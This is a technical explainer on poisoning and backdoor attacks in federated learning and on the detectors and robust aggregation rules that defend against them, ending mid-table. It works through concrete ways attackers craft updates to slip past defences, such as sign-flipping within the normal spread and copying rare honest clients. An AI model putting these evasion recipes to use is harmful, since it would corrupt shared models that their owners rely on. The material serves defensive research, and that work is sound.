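# Chaining attacker detection and robust aggregation in federated learning

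## How federated learning can be poisoned and where defences act

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. Phones, hospitals or banks (the clients) each train on their own records, and a central server combines the results into a shared model without seeing the records. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) lists uses including Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and the credit-risk models of WeBank, a Chinese bank. Because the server cannot watch the clients train, a client can deliberately send back a harmful contribution, which researchers call poisoning. Some defences work in two stages: a detector excludes clients that look malicious, then a robust aggregator combines the remaining contributions by a rule that limits how far a minority can move the result.

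### A training round and its weak point

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave the method its name and its standard form. At the start of a round the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current model. Each of them runs a few passes of gradient descent over its own data, which shifts the model's weights so as to reduce its errors there, and reports the result. The server averages what it receives, counting each client in proportion to the number of training examples it holds, and the averaged model goes out to the next random selection. This averaging rule is Federated Averaging, or FedAvg. If the client update uᵢ is the change that client i makes to the weights, and aᵢ its share of the round's examples, then

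new model = old model + a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ.

When the server simply averages client updates, a single malicious client can control the result. Suppose ten clients count equally, and nine honest ones each propose a change of +1 to one of the model's weights. If the tenth wants the average to be −5, it sends 10 × (−5) − 9 = −59, and the average is (9 − 59)/10 = −5 (own arithmetic). Adding honest clients does not prevent this, because against 999 of them the attacker can send −5,999. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that if the server adds up the updates with any fixed non-zero multipliers, one malicious client can make the result equal any vector it chooses.

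Their proof assumes the attacker can see every other client's update, but an attacker who can only estimate those updates can still come close to the target. If the attacker in the example guesses +1 for each honest update and the true value is +1.1, the average is −4.91 instead of −5. Blanchard and colleagues note that setting the malicious client's multiplier to zero would stop the attack, but the server would have to know which client that is. A −59 among nine updates of +1 is easy to pick out, so attackers who expect a defence send something less conspicuous.

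### Kinds of attack and measures of harm

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts a client's training examples, for instance by swapping their labels, and lets the client's unmodified software train on them. In model poisoning, the attacker takes over the client's software and writes the update directly, which takes more effort but gives the attacker more freedom. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate the difference with the function max(x, y). Its gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, so no choice of training data can produce another value, but an attacker who writes the update can insert any number. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, adds a hybrid class in which the attacker tampers with both the data and the training.

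Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack aims to lower the model's overall accuracy, and its harm is measured as the accuracy of a model trained without the attack minus that of the poisoned model. Even a small loss can be useful to an attacker because nobody notices it. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a handwriting model that reaches between 78% and 82% accuracy when it would have reached 85% without the attack. The operator has no unpoisoned model to compare it with, and so assumes the lower accuracy is the best the task allows.

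A backdoor attack makes the model give the attacker's chosen output on inputs that contain a trigger, and behave normally otherwise. The trigger may be artificial, such as a white square in the corner of a photograph, or a natural feature, such as a car's green colour. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a backdoor attacker needs ordinary accuracy to stay high, because an operator who saw a damaged model would not deploy it. Measuring only accuracy therefore gives almost no information about backdoors.

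Both measures fluctuate from round to round, so *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) averages them over the last tenth of training and also reports their variability. Many earlier papers give only the final round's attack success rate, which can make an unstable attack look more effective than it is.

### What the attacker can do and know

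A threat model states what a defence assumes about the attacker. The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) explains that the attacker could be the server or an eavesdropper. The defences discussed here assume an honest server and malicious clients. They leave open how many clients the attacker controls, whether those clients cooperate, and what they know.

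Attackers who cooperate can defeat a rule that withstands any single attacker. Suppose that, instead of averaging, the server adopts the one update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues show that this rule tolerates one malicious client but fails against two. In an example constructed for this report, eight honest clients send +1, one malicious client sends −5, and the other sends −53, which brings the average of all ten updates to −5. The rule always selects the update nearest the average, so the server adopts −5. Attackers do not always need to cooperate, though. *XFED* (2026) presents an attack whose clients do not collude, and in its tests on one dataset, only one defence contained the attack at every share of malicious clients from 1% to 30%.

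An attacker may know about the defence, the honest clients' updates, or both. It needs neither to send random noise or its own update with the sign reversed. Several of the stronger attacks that Zhang and colleagues catalogue use the mean and spread of the honest updates to craft a malicious update that falls just inside the normal range. Defence papers differ widely in how much they assume the attacker knows. In *FLAegis* (Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues, 2025), malicious clients see one another's updates but not the honest updates or the aggregation rule. The attacker in *SLVR* (2025) knows the whole protocol and its parameters, but not the honest updates. Fenaux and colleagues assume the attacker knows everything, including the honest updates, before it submits its own.

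Chen and colleagues consider that last assumption impractical, because a client may miss the deadline if it waits for everyone else's update before computing its own. Fenaux and colleagues in effect reply with the cryptographer's argument that a defence which holds against an all-knowing opponent will also hold against weaker ones. Both points seem right, though the first concerns how much risk a system runs today and the second concerns whether a defence has a flaw. The assumption that the attacker knows the defence is easier to accept, since the attacker can read a published method. An attack designed with that knowledge is called an adaptive attack.

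### How many clients a real attacker controls

Estimates of the share of clients that are malicious differ by a factor of several thousand, so a defence may look essential under the highest estimates but pointless under the lowest.

In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues reviewed research that typically tested untargeted attacks with 20% to 50% of clients malicious. They objected that 25% of Gboard's roughly one billion installations would be 250 million phones. Each device costs around $25, not counting the cost of breaking into it. The attacker must then evade anti-malware services and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the app, and a team that good could make more money from bank fraud. The reviewers put the practical limit at 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. For Gboard, 0.01% is still 100,000 devices, or $2.5 million in hardware (own arithmetic).

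At those shares they found plain averaging to be, in their words, "highly robust". The numbers are more mixed than that.

| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

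Losing nine or ten points to one malicious client in ten thousand is a good reason to have some defence. Robust aggregation rules kept the loss below one point in most settings, even with 1% malicious clients. The stronger finding is that a simple cap on the length of each update protected about as well as the sophisticated rules.

This estimate depends on a very large population and on an operator who keeps fake accounts out. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, trace much of the disagreement to the second condition. Researchers assume that an attacker controls less than 1% of clients if it has to compromise real devices, but more than 10% if it can register fake clients, for example by running many emulated phones on one computer. Mozaffari and colleagues add an intermediate case, in which the attacker compromises a few real devices and uses their data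 to make a large number of fake clients more convincing. Federations of organisations, by contrast, have at most about a hundred members, all of whom take part in every round, so a single rogue bank in a federation of ten makes up 10% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that contracts and professionally maintained software make such an attack unlikely.

Newer papers still disagree about what share of clients to assume is malicious. Chen and colleagues argue for 1% to 10%, with the server choosing clients at random. *SLVR* treats a small share such as 10% as standard, while *OptiGradTrust* (2025) describes a threat model with up to 30% as realistic. Fenaux and colleagues go up to 8 clients in 20 as a deliberate worst case. None of these figures is a count of attackers found in a deployed system; Shejwalkar and colleagues took their ranges from surveys and discussion among experts.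 The low estimates seem right for a phone keyboard whose maker checks its devices, and the double-digit ones mainly for services where anyone can enrol a client. Operators do not seem alarmed, since 11 of the 14 software platforms in Chen and colleagues' table offer no defence against poisoning.

### Honest majorities and unusual honest clients

Most defences assume that fewer than half of the clients are malicious (f < n/2). The server receives unlabelled updates, and unless it has trusted data of its own, it can only judge them by what most clients do. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) explains that if malicious clients form the majority, they define the dominant behaviour that the server observes. For example, when the detector of Mármol Campos and colleagues flags a possible attack, it sorts the clients into two groups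 and excludes the smaller one, so it would exclude the honest clients if most clients were malicious. Some rules require slightly more than an honest majority. Krum, which selects the update closest to its nearest neighbours, needs 2f + 2 < n, so it tolerates 8 malicious clients out of 20 but not 9.

Honest clients must be the majority among those the server picks in each round. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws 10 at random, at least half of the draw is malicious in about one round in 1,500. With 30 malicious clients, this happens in about one round in seven (own arithmetic for both figures). Random selection also makes it harder for an attacker to have enough clients in every round. Chen and colleagues calculate that an attacker who wants at least 4 of the 10 places with 99% probability must control 71 of the 100 clients; an exact count for draws without replacement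 gives 69. Experiments that fix the number of attackers in every round therefore give attackers a consistent presence that they would lack in practice.

Honest clients can differ widely from one another even when they are the majority. McMahan and colleagues observed that one user's data will not represent the population, because it reflects how that person uses the phone. Such data is non-IID, meaning that the clients' datasets come from different distributions. In the experiments of Mármol Campos and colleagues, clients hold handwriting samples from 47 of the 62 character classes on average, so a typical client has no examples of about a quarter of the classes the model must learn. Hardware also makes clients differ, as Chen and colleagues note, since slower devices train for fewer passes.

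Suppose seven honest clients propose +1 and two, whose users write in a less common language, propose +4. The honest average is 5/3. A malicious client that sends +2 is closer to that average than any honest client is, and a detector that looks for outliers will flag the two honest +4s first (own arithmetic). The honest variance V, the mean squared distance of the honest updates from their average, is 14/9 here and would be zero if all nine agreed. *SpectralKrum* (2025) describes the same failure for Krum, which relies on honest updates forming one tight cluster. When they form several, Krum may select an attacker placed between them. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) presents attacks that exploit differences between honest updates. These attacks got past the defences of the time, most of which assumed identical data across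 clients.

### Excluding suspects and limiting influence

A server can defend against poisoning by detecting malicious clients and excluding them before aggregation, or by combining all the updates in a way that no minority can dominate. Correct detection removes an attacker's influence entirely, but Mármol Campos and colleagues describe detection methods as sensitive to noise and in need of careful tuning. Robust aggregation does not need to identify attackers. For example, the median of nine updates of +1 and one of −59 is +1. However, robust aggregation rules typically degrade when the share of malicious clients is high.

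The pipeline joins the two. The detector looks at all n updates and returns a set A of accepted clients, and the robust aggregator R sees only those:

new model = old model + R({uᵢ : i in A}).

If the detector accepts everyone, the formula reduces to ordinary robust aggregation. If R is the plain average, detection is the only defence, and a single missed attacker can influence the result as much as in the ten-client example. *FLAegis* follows the formula directly, using a clustering step to produce A and a frequency-based rule as R. Its stated reason for adding detection is to reduce the malicious share to a level that robust aggregation can handle.

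To apply the formula, the server must see each update separately. Some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that hides individual updates from the server, so this kind of detector cannot inspect them. More than half of the industrial platforms that Chen and colleagues surveyed do not use secure aggregation.

A detector has two error rates: the miss rate q is the share of malicious clients that it accepts, and the false-exclusion rate p is the share of honest clients that it excludes. In a round with f malicious and h honest clients, the aggregator receives qf malicious updates and (1 − p)h honest ones. The aggregator then has to deal with the attackers that the detector missed. False exclusions reduce the training data, and on non-IID data they are likely to fall on clients with rare data, whose loss harms the model most.

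Papers do not always report q and p separately. Mármol Campos and colleagues measure detection as the proportion of all clients, honest and malicious, that the detector classifies correctly. In a round of 50 clients, 10 of them malicious, a detector that scores 90% on this measure makes five errors. If all five are missed attackers, then q = 50% and p = 0, and the aggregator gets 45 updates, 5 of them malicious. If all five are honest clients wrongly excluded, then q = 0 and p = 12.5%, and the aggregator gets 35 updates, all honest (own arithmetic).

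## How detectors decide which clients to exclude

A detector must decide from long lists of numbers whether to exclude each client, usually without knowing how many attackers there are or what they want. FLAegis, a pipeline by Mármol Campos and colleagues, does this in four steps, each of which works only under certain conditions.

### The FLAegis detector, step by step

The server first puts all the weights a client sent into one long list. It divides the range of values into 45 bands of equal width and replaces each weight with a symbol for its band. The server uses this technique from time-series analysis, called Symbolic Aggregate approXimation (SAX), to remove small fluctuations and enlarge the differences that matter.

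Whether a small change in a weight is visible depends on where the values fall relative to the band boundaries. If the weights range from −0.9 to +0.9, each band is 0.04 wide, and one band runs from −0.02 to +0.02. A change from −0.019 to +0.019 stays within that band and is lost, while a change from +0.019 to +0.021 moves the weight into the next band (own arithmetic). An attack that shifts many weights slightly is therefore visible only if enough of them cross a boundary. If the server sets the range from the values it receives, a single extreme weight of +90 makes each band about 2 wide and puts every ordinary weight into the same band.

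In the second step the server compares every pair of clients (1,225 pairs for 50 clients) using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. FLAegis compares the clients' weights rather than the changes they made, which makes attackers hard to distinguish. Suppose a model has two weights, (10, 0), an honest client moves it to (10, 1), and an attacker moves it to (10, −1). The two changes are opposites, with a similarity of −1, but the resulting weights have a similarity of 0.98 because both contain the same old model (own arithmetic). Mármol Campos and colleagues added SAX because earlier papers had found that cosine similarity alone often fails to separate honest from malicious clients.

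The third step is spectral clustering. The server treats the clients as a network in which the strength of each link is the similarity of the two clients. If W is the table of similarities and D is a diagonal matrix with each client's total similarity, the server computes L = D − W and uses the eigenvectors of L to give each client a new position. Clients with strong links end up close together, and k-means then sorts them into clusters. The server does not have to choose the number of clusters in advance, because it can estimate the number from the eigenvalues of L. If there are two groups with no links between them, L has exactly two eigenvalues equal to zero, one for each group. Real groups have some links between them, so the server needs a rule for how large the gap between consecutive eigenvalues must be to indicate the number of clusters.

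If only one cluster appears, FLAegis accepts every client. If more appear, it treats this as evidence of an attack, which is correct only when honest clients form a single cluster. On the non-IID handwriting data, honest clients often formed several clusters, and the detector excluded roughly 9 to 12 of the 50 clients even with no attackers present.

The fourth step excludes the smaller of two clusters, which works only if most clients are honest and the split falls between them and the attackers. Suppose 28 honest clients have common data, 12 have rare data, and 10 malicious clients send updates close to those of the 28. The widest gap may well separate the 12 from all the others. In that case the server excludes the 12 and accepts all 10 attackers, so p = 30%, q = 100%, and the malicious share rises from 20% to 26% (own arithmetic). The third step might have found three clusters here, but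 the final split does not use that result.

### What other detectors measure

*Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents SignGuard, which filters updates by length and by sign in parallel and accepts only those that pass both filters. The length filter divides the length (norm) of each update by the median length and accepts results between 0.1 and 3.0. The lower limit is loose because a short update does little harm. The sign filter selects a random tenth of the model's weights and calculates the shares of positive, negative and zero entries for those weights in each update. It then groups the clients by these shares and accepts the largest group. The server shortens any accepted updates that are longer than the median, then averages all the accepted updates.

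SignGuard counts signs to catch an attack named "A Little Is Enough" (LIE). For each weight, the attackers estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the clients' updates, and send μ − zσ with a small z. If μ = 0.1, σ = 0.5 and z = 0.3, they send −0.05, which is well inside the normal spread but has the opposite sign to the mean (own arithmetic). Xu and colleagues prove that such an update can be closer to the true average than some honest updates, in both distance and cosine similarity. Sign counts reveal the attack because it flips the signs of many entries at once. In a test on photographs with 20% malicious clients and identically distributed data, SignGuard accepted 95% of honest updates and none of the LIE updates.

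SignGuard did much worse against attackers who reversed their updates. For the image model in that test, positive and negative entries were about equally common, so reversing all the signs hardly changed the counts. SignGuard accepted 39% of the malicious updates and only 69% of the honest ones. A variant that also uses cosine similarity accepted 10% of the malicious updates, but it accepted fewer than 80% of honest updates under every attack in the comparison.

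FLDetector compares each client with its own past. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, start from the fact that an honest client's gradient changes in a predictable way when the model moves:

predicted update = previous update + H × (current model − previous model).

H is the Hessian, which describes how fast the gradient changes as the weights change. The server cannot compute it for each client, so it estimates a single H for all clients from the last ten rounds. It measures the distance between each client's actual update and the prediction, divides it by the sum of all clients' distances, and averages the result over ten rounds to get a suspicion score. The server then runs a statistical test to check whether the scores form more than one group. If they do, it splits the clients in two and excludes the group with the higher average score, even if that group is larger.

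A model with one weight shows what this signal can and cannot detect. If H = 1 and the weight moves from 0 to 1, the server predicts that each client's gradient will rise by 1. An honest client with unusual data might have sent −5 in the previous round. The server predicts −4, and the client sends −4 if its gradient changes at the normal rate, so unusual data alone does not make it suspicious. An attacker who reverses the same gradients sends +5 and then +4. The server predicts +6, so the error is 2. However, an honest client whose gradient changes three times as fast as normal goes from −5 to −2, and its error is also 2 (own arithmetic).

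In the original tests on handwriting data, FLDetector missed no attackers but excluded up to 20% of honest clients. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reported that FLDetector could not detect malicious clients accurately in many cases because of non-IID data. FLDetector also needs each client's previous update. Zhang, Cao and colleagues had every client take part in every round, but a phone that the server picks at random may not have taken part for weeks.

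FedDMC, as Mármol Campos and colleagues describe it, first applies principal component analysis to keep only the few directions in which the clients differ most. It then builds a tree by repeatedly joining the closest clients or groups. Working down from the top, it marks any branch with fewer than a minimum number of clients as malicious, continues along the other branch, and stops once it has marked half the clients. Attackers can escape if there are enough of them to form a branch of the minimum size, or if their updates differ from honest ones in a direction that the first step discards. On non-IID data, the directions it keeps may mostly reflect differences between honest clients. Mármol Campos and colleagues had to reduce their model to three directions, and report that this badly weakened FedDMC's ability to tell clients apart.

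*LoMar* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2022) compares how crowded the space is around each update and around its k nearest neighbours, where k is at most 40% of the number of clients. The server estimates the density of updates at each point and computes a score F, the average density around the neighbours divided by the density around the update itself. It does this separately for the weights belonging to each output label and multiplies the results. By this formula, an isolated update scores well above 1, and an update in a region as dense as its neighbours' regions scores about 1.

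This local view can protect a small honest group that is far from the majority, as long as its members resemble one another. The group must have more than k members, or their k nearest neighbours will include outsiders. Attackers who send nearly identical updates benefit from the same property, since their updates also form a dense group.

### Exclusion for one round and exclusion that lasts

FLAegis, SignGuard and LoMar judge clients afresh in every round, so a client excluded in one round can take part in the next. SignGuard has to work this way because Xu and colleagues assume that updates arrive anonymously. Once FLDetector flags clients, by contrast, the server stops training, removes them permanently and restarts from the beginning. The restart also discards any effect the attackers had already had on the model, which matters because detection begins only in round 50.

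Permanent exclusion increases the effect of both correct and incorrect decisions. If a detector misses half the attackers in each round, independently, and permanently removes those it catches, only 3% of them are left after five rounds. But if it wrongly flags just 1% of honest clients per round, it removes 63% of them within 100 rounds (own arithmetic for both). FLDetector limits this risk by averaging over ten rounds before deciding and by removing clients only once. In practice, however, errors are rarely independent. A client with unusual data will still have it in later rounds, so even a detector that keeps no record of past rounds may exclude that client repeatedly.

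FedDMC takes a middle course by keeping a running record for each client:

new record = α × old record + (1 − α) × current verdict.

The record starts at 0.5, and a verdict of 1 means malicious. Suppose α = 0.9 and the server excludes clients whose record is above 0.5. A client that passes ten rounds has a record of 0.17, so one false alarm will not exclude it. But if the client starts attacking right after those ten rounds, and the detector flags it every time, the server still accepts it for the first four rounds of the attack (own arithmetic).

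Remembering clients' past behaviour depends on stable identities, because an attacker who can register fake clients can replace the ones that the server removes. Tests can also put detectors that use memory at a disadvantage. Mármol Campos and colleagues choose new malicious clients at random in every round, so past behaviour does not help the server identify the current ones. This may have contributed to FedDMC's poor results in their comparison, although they attribute those results to the reduction to three directions.

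### What a detector can guarantee

None of the theorems for the detectors covered here puts a useful limit on both the miss rate and the false-exclusion rate. The theorem for FLDetector shows that an honest client's expected suspicion score is lower than a malicious client's. It requires identically distributed data, a smooth loss function, a small learning rate, plain averaging as the aggregation rule, and attackers who only reverse their updates. Even under these conditions, the theorem compares only expected scores. An honest client can still score higher than a malicious one, and the theorem does not limit how often this happens.

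LoMar's theorem deals only with false exclusions. It bounds the probability that an honest client's score F is above a threshold ε:

P(F > ε) ≤ exp(−4π(ε − 1)²(k + 1)²b / (k(2k + ε + 1)²v²)).

Here b is the bandwidth, which sets how much the density estimate smooths over distance, and v is the volume of the neighbourhood. The algorithm never uses a threshold above 1, and at ε = 1 the right-hand side equals 1, so the bound is uninformative. At ε = 2, with b/v² set to 1 for illustration, the bound is 86% for 20 neighbours and 97% for 100 (own arithmetic). Smaller neighbourhoods or a larger bandwidth would tighten it. Li and colleagues also contradict themselves about which side of the threshold is malicious. Their theorem counts an honest client above it as a false alarm, but their algorithm accepts clients at or above it and excludes the rest. As printed, the theorem therefore does not bound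 the algorithm's false-exclusion rate.

Xu and colleagues prove that training with SignGuard converges to within some error, but they assume rather than prove that only a limited number of attackers pass the filters and that the aggregate stays close to the honest average when they do. They also show that on non-IID data some error remains even if the filters catch every attacker, because the model never learns from the data the attackers' clients should have contributed.

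A filter can have a stronger guarantee if it does not need to label clients correctly. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) presents RandEigen, which finds the direction in which the updates vary most, removes those that lie far out along it, and repeats until the process settles. In expectation, the distance between the average of the remaining updates and the honest average is at most a fixed multiple of the honest updates' spread, however many weights the model has. Some attackers may remain, as long as they do not move the average much.

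This proof holds only if fewer than one in twelve clients are malicious (at most 4 out of 50), although RandEigen still worked in tests with 20% malicious clients. It also requires any large subset of the honest updates to have nearly the same average as the whole set, which is harder to satisfy when a few clients hold very different data. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an attack could succeed while barely shifting the average in any one round, which the guarantee does not cover.

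### Imitators and honest clients with rare data

If a malicious client sends exactly what an honest client sends, a detector that looks only at the current updates has to accept both or exclude both. Malicious clients can therefore give some honest updates too much weight by sending copies of them. In the earlier example of seven honest updates of +1 and two of +4, three attackers who copy the +4 raise the average from 1.67 to 2.25 (own arithmetic).

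Mármol Campos and colleagues test a version of this, the mimic attack, in which all the malicious clients copy a single update that is far from the average. Exact copies can be recognized because they match one another more closely than honest updates do. Without SAX, the detector classified every client correctly under this attack, but with SAX its accuracy fell to 82% when 40% of clients were malicious. Mármol Campos and colleagues suggest that SAX gives the copies and other clients similar symbols. Adding a little random noise to each copy would presumably keep the detector without SAX from recognizing them too.

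Detectors can mistake honest clients with rare data for attackers, because rare data makes their updates differ from the majority's. For example, a handwriting model with 62 character classes might initially give each class a probability of 1/62, or 1.6%. A client with no examples of the letter Q trains the model to predict Q less often, by an amount proportional to that 1.6%. A client whose examples are 5% Qs trains it to predict Q more often, by an amount proportional to 5% − 1.6% = 3.4% (own arithmetic). If only five clients in 50 write Qs, those five are outliers on the weights where the model most needs their updates. A client with other letters falsely relabelled as Q would push those weights in the same direction.

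More varied data also makes attackers harder to find because, as Li and colleagues observe, a wider spread of honest updates leaves more room to hide among them. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that existing detectors often mistake honest clients for malicious ones, especially when targeted and untargeted attacks happen together. Its method, SafeFL, detects malicious clients using a dataset that the server generates. This reference does not depend on what most clients do, but it has to resemble the clients' data. Zhang, Cao and colleagues point out that FLTrust, an earlier defence that relies on clean data at the server, performs poorly when that data differs too much from the clients'.

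### Detection when the server cannot see the updates

All these detectors need access to individual updates, which secure aggregation is designed to hide. In a simple version, two clients agree on a secret random number, say 700. One adds it to its update of +1 and sends 701, and the other subtracts it from its update of +3 and sends −697. The server adds the two messages and gets the correct total, +4, without learning either update (own arithmetic). With many clients and many weights, the server still learns only the sum, so it cannot count signs, compute similarities or exclude any client.

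Some recent protocols give the server only enough information to compare clients. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Egger and Bitar, 2025) uses secret sharing, in which each client splits its update into pieces and sends a different piece to each of the other clients. To hide the number 5, for example, a client can pick a random slope, say 3, and send out points on the line 5 + 3x. One client gets 8 (at x = 1) and another gets 11 (at x = 2). Neither can work out the 5 alone, but they can together. To protect against z clients who pool their pieces, the protocol replaces the line with a curve of degree z.

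Clients can do arithmetic on these pieces without knowing what they represent. Each client takes the pieces it holds from two other clients, subtracts one from the other, squares the result, adds some randomness, and sends it to the server. With enough of these results, the server reconstructs the distance between the two clients' updates, but not the updates themselves. It uses the distances to find each client's nearest neighbours. Further steps combine each client's update with those of its neighbours and apply a robust rule such as Krum to the mixtures. The server ends up with the distances between updates and between mixtures, and the final aggregate.

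The protocol requires n > 3f and n > 2(z + f). With 50 clients (n), 10 of them malicious (f), it can therefore protect honest clients' privacy against up to 14 (z) who pool what they know (own arithmetic). But each client's traffic grows with the number of weights times n², a factor of 2,500 for 50 clients, ignoring constant factors. Egger and Bitar reduce this traffic by having clients send much shorter estimates of their gradients, and they tested that version on fine-tuning language models.

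Distances would be enough for some of the detectors above but not for others. FedDMC's tree and principal components can both be computed from the distances between clients. SignGuard and FLAegis need the individual entries of each update to count signs or assign bands. FLDetector needs to compare a client's update with its update from the previous round, but the server doesn't get that distance because the protocol runs separately in every round.

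## What robust aggregation guarantees about the updates it receives

A robust aggregator receives N updates, of which H are honest, and must estimate the average of the honest updates without knowing which ones they are. If a detector runs first, N is the number of clients it accepts and H is the number of those that are honest, so the other N − H are attackers it missed. Without a detector, N and H equal n and h for the whole round. Every guarantee below needs at least an honest majority, H > N/2.

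### Five rules on seven numbers

Suppose five honest clients send 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 for one weight of the model, and two attackers each send a number of their choice. The honest average is 4. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each weight separately. For each weight, the trimmed mean discards the N − H largest and N − H smallest values (two at each end here) and averages the rest. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. For a single weight it equals the ordinary median, but for many weights it has no formula, so the server has to approximate it step by step.

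For each update, Krum sums the squared distances to the H nearest updates, counting the update itself, and then selects the update with the smallest sum. The original version by Blanchard and colleagues counts one neighbour fewer. MultiKrum averages the m updates with the smallest sums, with m set to 5 in this example.

| Rule | Attackers send −1,000 | Attackers send 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −282.9 | 2.9 |
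| Median and geometric median | 2 | 2 |
| Trimmed mean | 2 | 2 |
| Krum | 4 | 1 |
| MultiKrum | 4 | 1.2 |

The crude attack ruins the plain average, but Krum and MultiKrum still return exactly the honest average because no honest client has an attacker among its five nearest updates. The modest attack harms them more. Its two zeros add to the cluster of low values, so Krum selects 1, and MultiKrum keeps both attackers' updates while dropping the honest 4 and 10 (own arithmetic for the table and this paragraph).

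With several weights, the two medians can differ sharply. If three honest clients send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), so the model doesn't change. The geometric median is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the same as the average (own arithmetic).

Robust rules can reduce accuracy even when nobody is attacking. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 20 honest clients that held different digits, with some digits much rarer than others. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9%, the geometric median 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median 80.4%. The models trained with the robust rules had learned only the two or three most common digits. In a second test, 5 of 25 clients copied one honest client's updates. Plain averaging reached 92.7% and Krum 37.3%. When the clients' data was identically distributed, Krum and the medians stayed within about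 three points of plain averaging in both tests.

### A coefficient for the worst case

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, measure a rule's robustness with a single number, the robustness coefficient κ. With f = N − H attackers, a rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any N updates and for every subset S of H of them,

‖F(x₁, …, x_N) − average of S‖² ≤ κ × variance of S.

When S is the set of honest updates, its variance is the honest variance V defined earlier. The condition has to hold for every subset because the server has no way to identify the honest one. If the seven updates are 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the attackers could also be the clients that sent 4 and 10, and the honest average would then be 1.2. The median is 2, which differs from that average by 0.8 and from the true honest average by 2.

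No rule can make κ arbitrarily small. Suppose 40 of 50 clients send 0 and 10 send 1. If the 40 are honest, their variance is zero, so the rule must return exactly 0. But the 10 could be honest clients with rare data, while 10 of the clients sending 0 are malicious. The honest average is then 0.25 and the honest variance 0.1875. The rule receives the same updates, so it still returns 0, and its squared error is 0.0625, a third of the variance. For general N and H, the same argument shows that κ is at least (N − H)/(2H − N).

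Allouah and colleagues prove coefficients for four rules, and Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum*, restate three of them in terms of N and H:

- Krum: 6H/(2H − N)
- geometric median (and coordinate-wise median): 4H²/(2H − N)²
- trimmed mean: 6H(N − H)/(2H − N)²

The coefficients depend only on the share of malicious updates, so they are the same for 20 clients as for 500 if 30% are malicious in both cases. The values below are for 50 updates (own arithmetic).

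| Honest updates | Krum | Both medians | Trimmed mean | Lower bound for any rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 6.75 | 5.06 | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| 40 | 8.00 | 7.11 | 2.67 | 0.33 |
| 35 | 10.50 | 12.25 | 7.88 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 18.00 | 36.00 | 36.00 | 2.00 |
| 26 | 78.00 | 676.00 | 936.00 | 12.00 |

The coefficient applies to squared distances. With 45 honest updates out of 50, the trimmed mean's result is at most 0.92 times as far from the honest average as a typical honest update is, measured by root-mean-square distance. With 30, it may be up to six times as far. All the coefficients become infinite at the breakdown point, H = N/2. This steep rise is the main reason to remove attackers first, since the trimmed mean's bound on squared distance is 43 times tighter with 5 attackers among 50 updates than with 20 (own arithmetic). A real detector also removes honest clients, which complicates the bound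 for a whole pipeline.

The proof for the trimmed mean shows why its coefficient is so small when attackers are few. An attacker's value survives trimming only if it lies between values discarded at both ends. Enough of the discarded values are honest that each surviving attacker's value can be paired with a discarded honest value at least as far from the honest average. The remaining attackers can therefore do no more harm than the loss of those honest values, of which there are at most 2(N − H), so the possible error shrinks as N − H does.

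Krum and the medians lack this property. Suppose 24 honest clients send −1, another 24 send +1, and a single attacker sends +1. The honest average is 0 and the honest variance is 1, but Krum and both medians return +1, so their squared error is 1, equal to the variance. The trimmed mean drops one value at each end and returns 1/47, or about 0.02 (own arithmetic). Allouah and colleagues use this construction to prove that the coefficients of Krum and the medians cannot fall below ⅓, however small the malicious share.

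Unlike the medians, the trimmed mean and Krum also need to know the number of attackers, or at least an upper limit on it, because it determines how many values to discard or neighbours to count.

### The first proof for MultiKrum

Practitioners have generally preferred MultiKrum to Krum, although Blanchard and colleagues proposed it without a proof. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, supply the first one. They also define the coefficient more strictly, as the smallest κ that works for a given rule. By that definition, the coefficients in the table above are only upper bounds on the true ones. For Krum they lower the constant 6 to (√2 + 1)², about 5.83. For MultiKrum that averages as many updates as there are honest clients (m = H), the upper bound is

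H/(2H − N) × (√((2H − N)/H) + √(2(N − H)/H) + (N − H)/H)²,

unless Krum's bound is smaller, in which case that one applies. They also construct examples that set lower bounds. With 50 updates, the true coefficients lie in these ranges (own arithmetic).

| Malicious updates | Krum | MultiKrum (m = H) |
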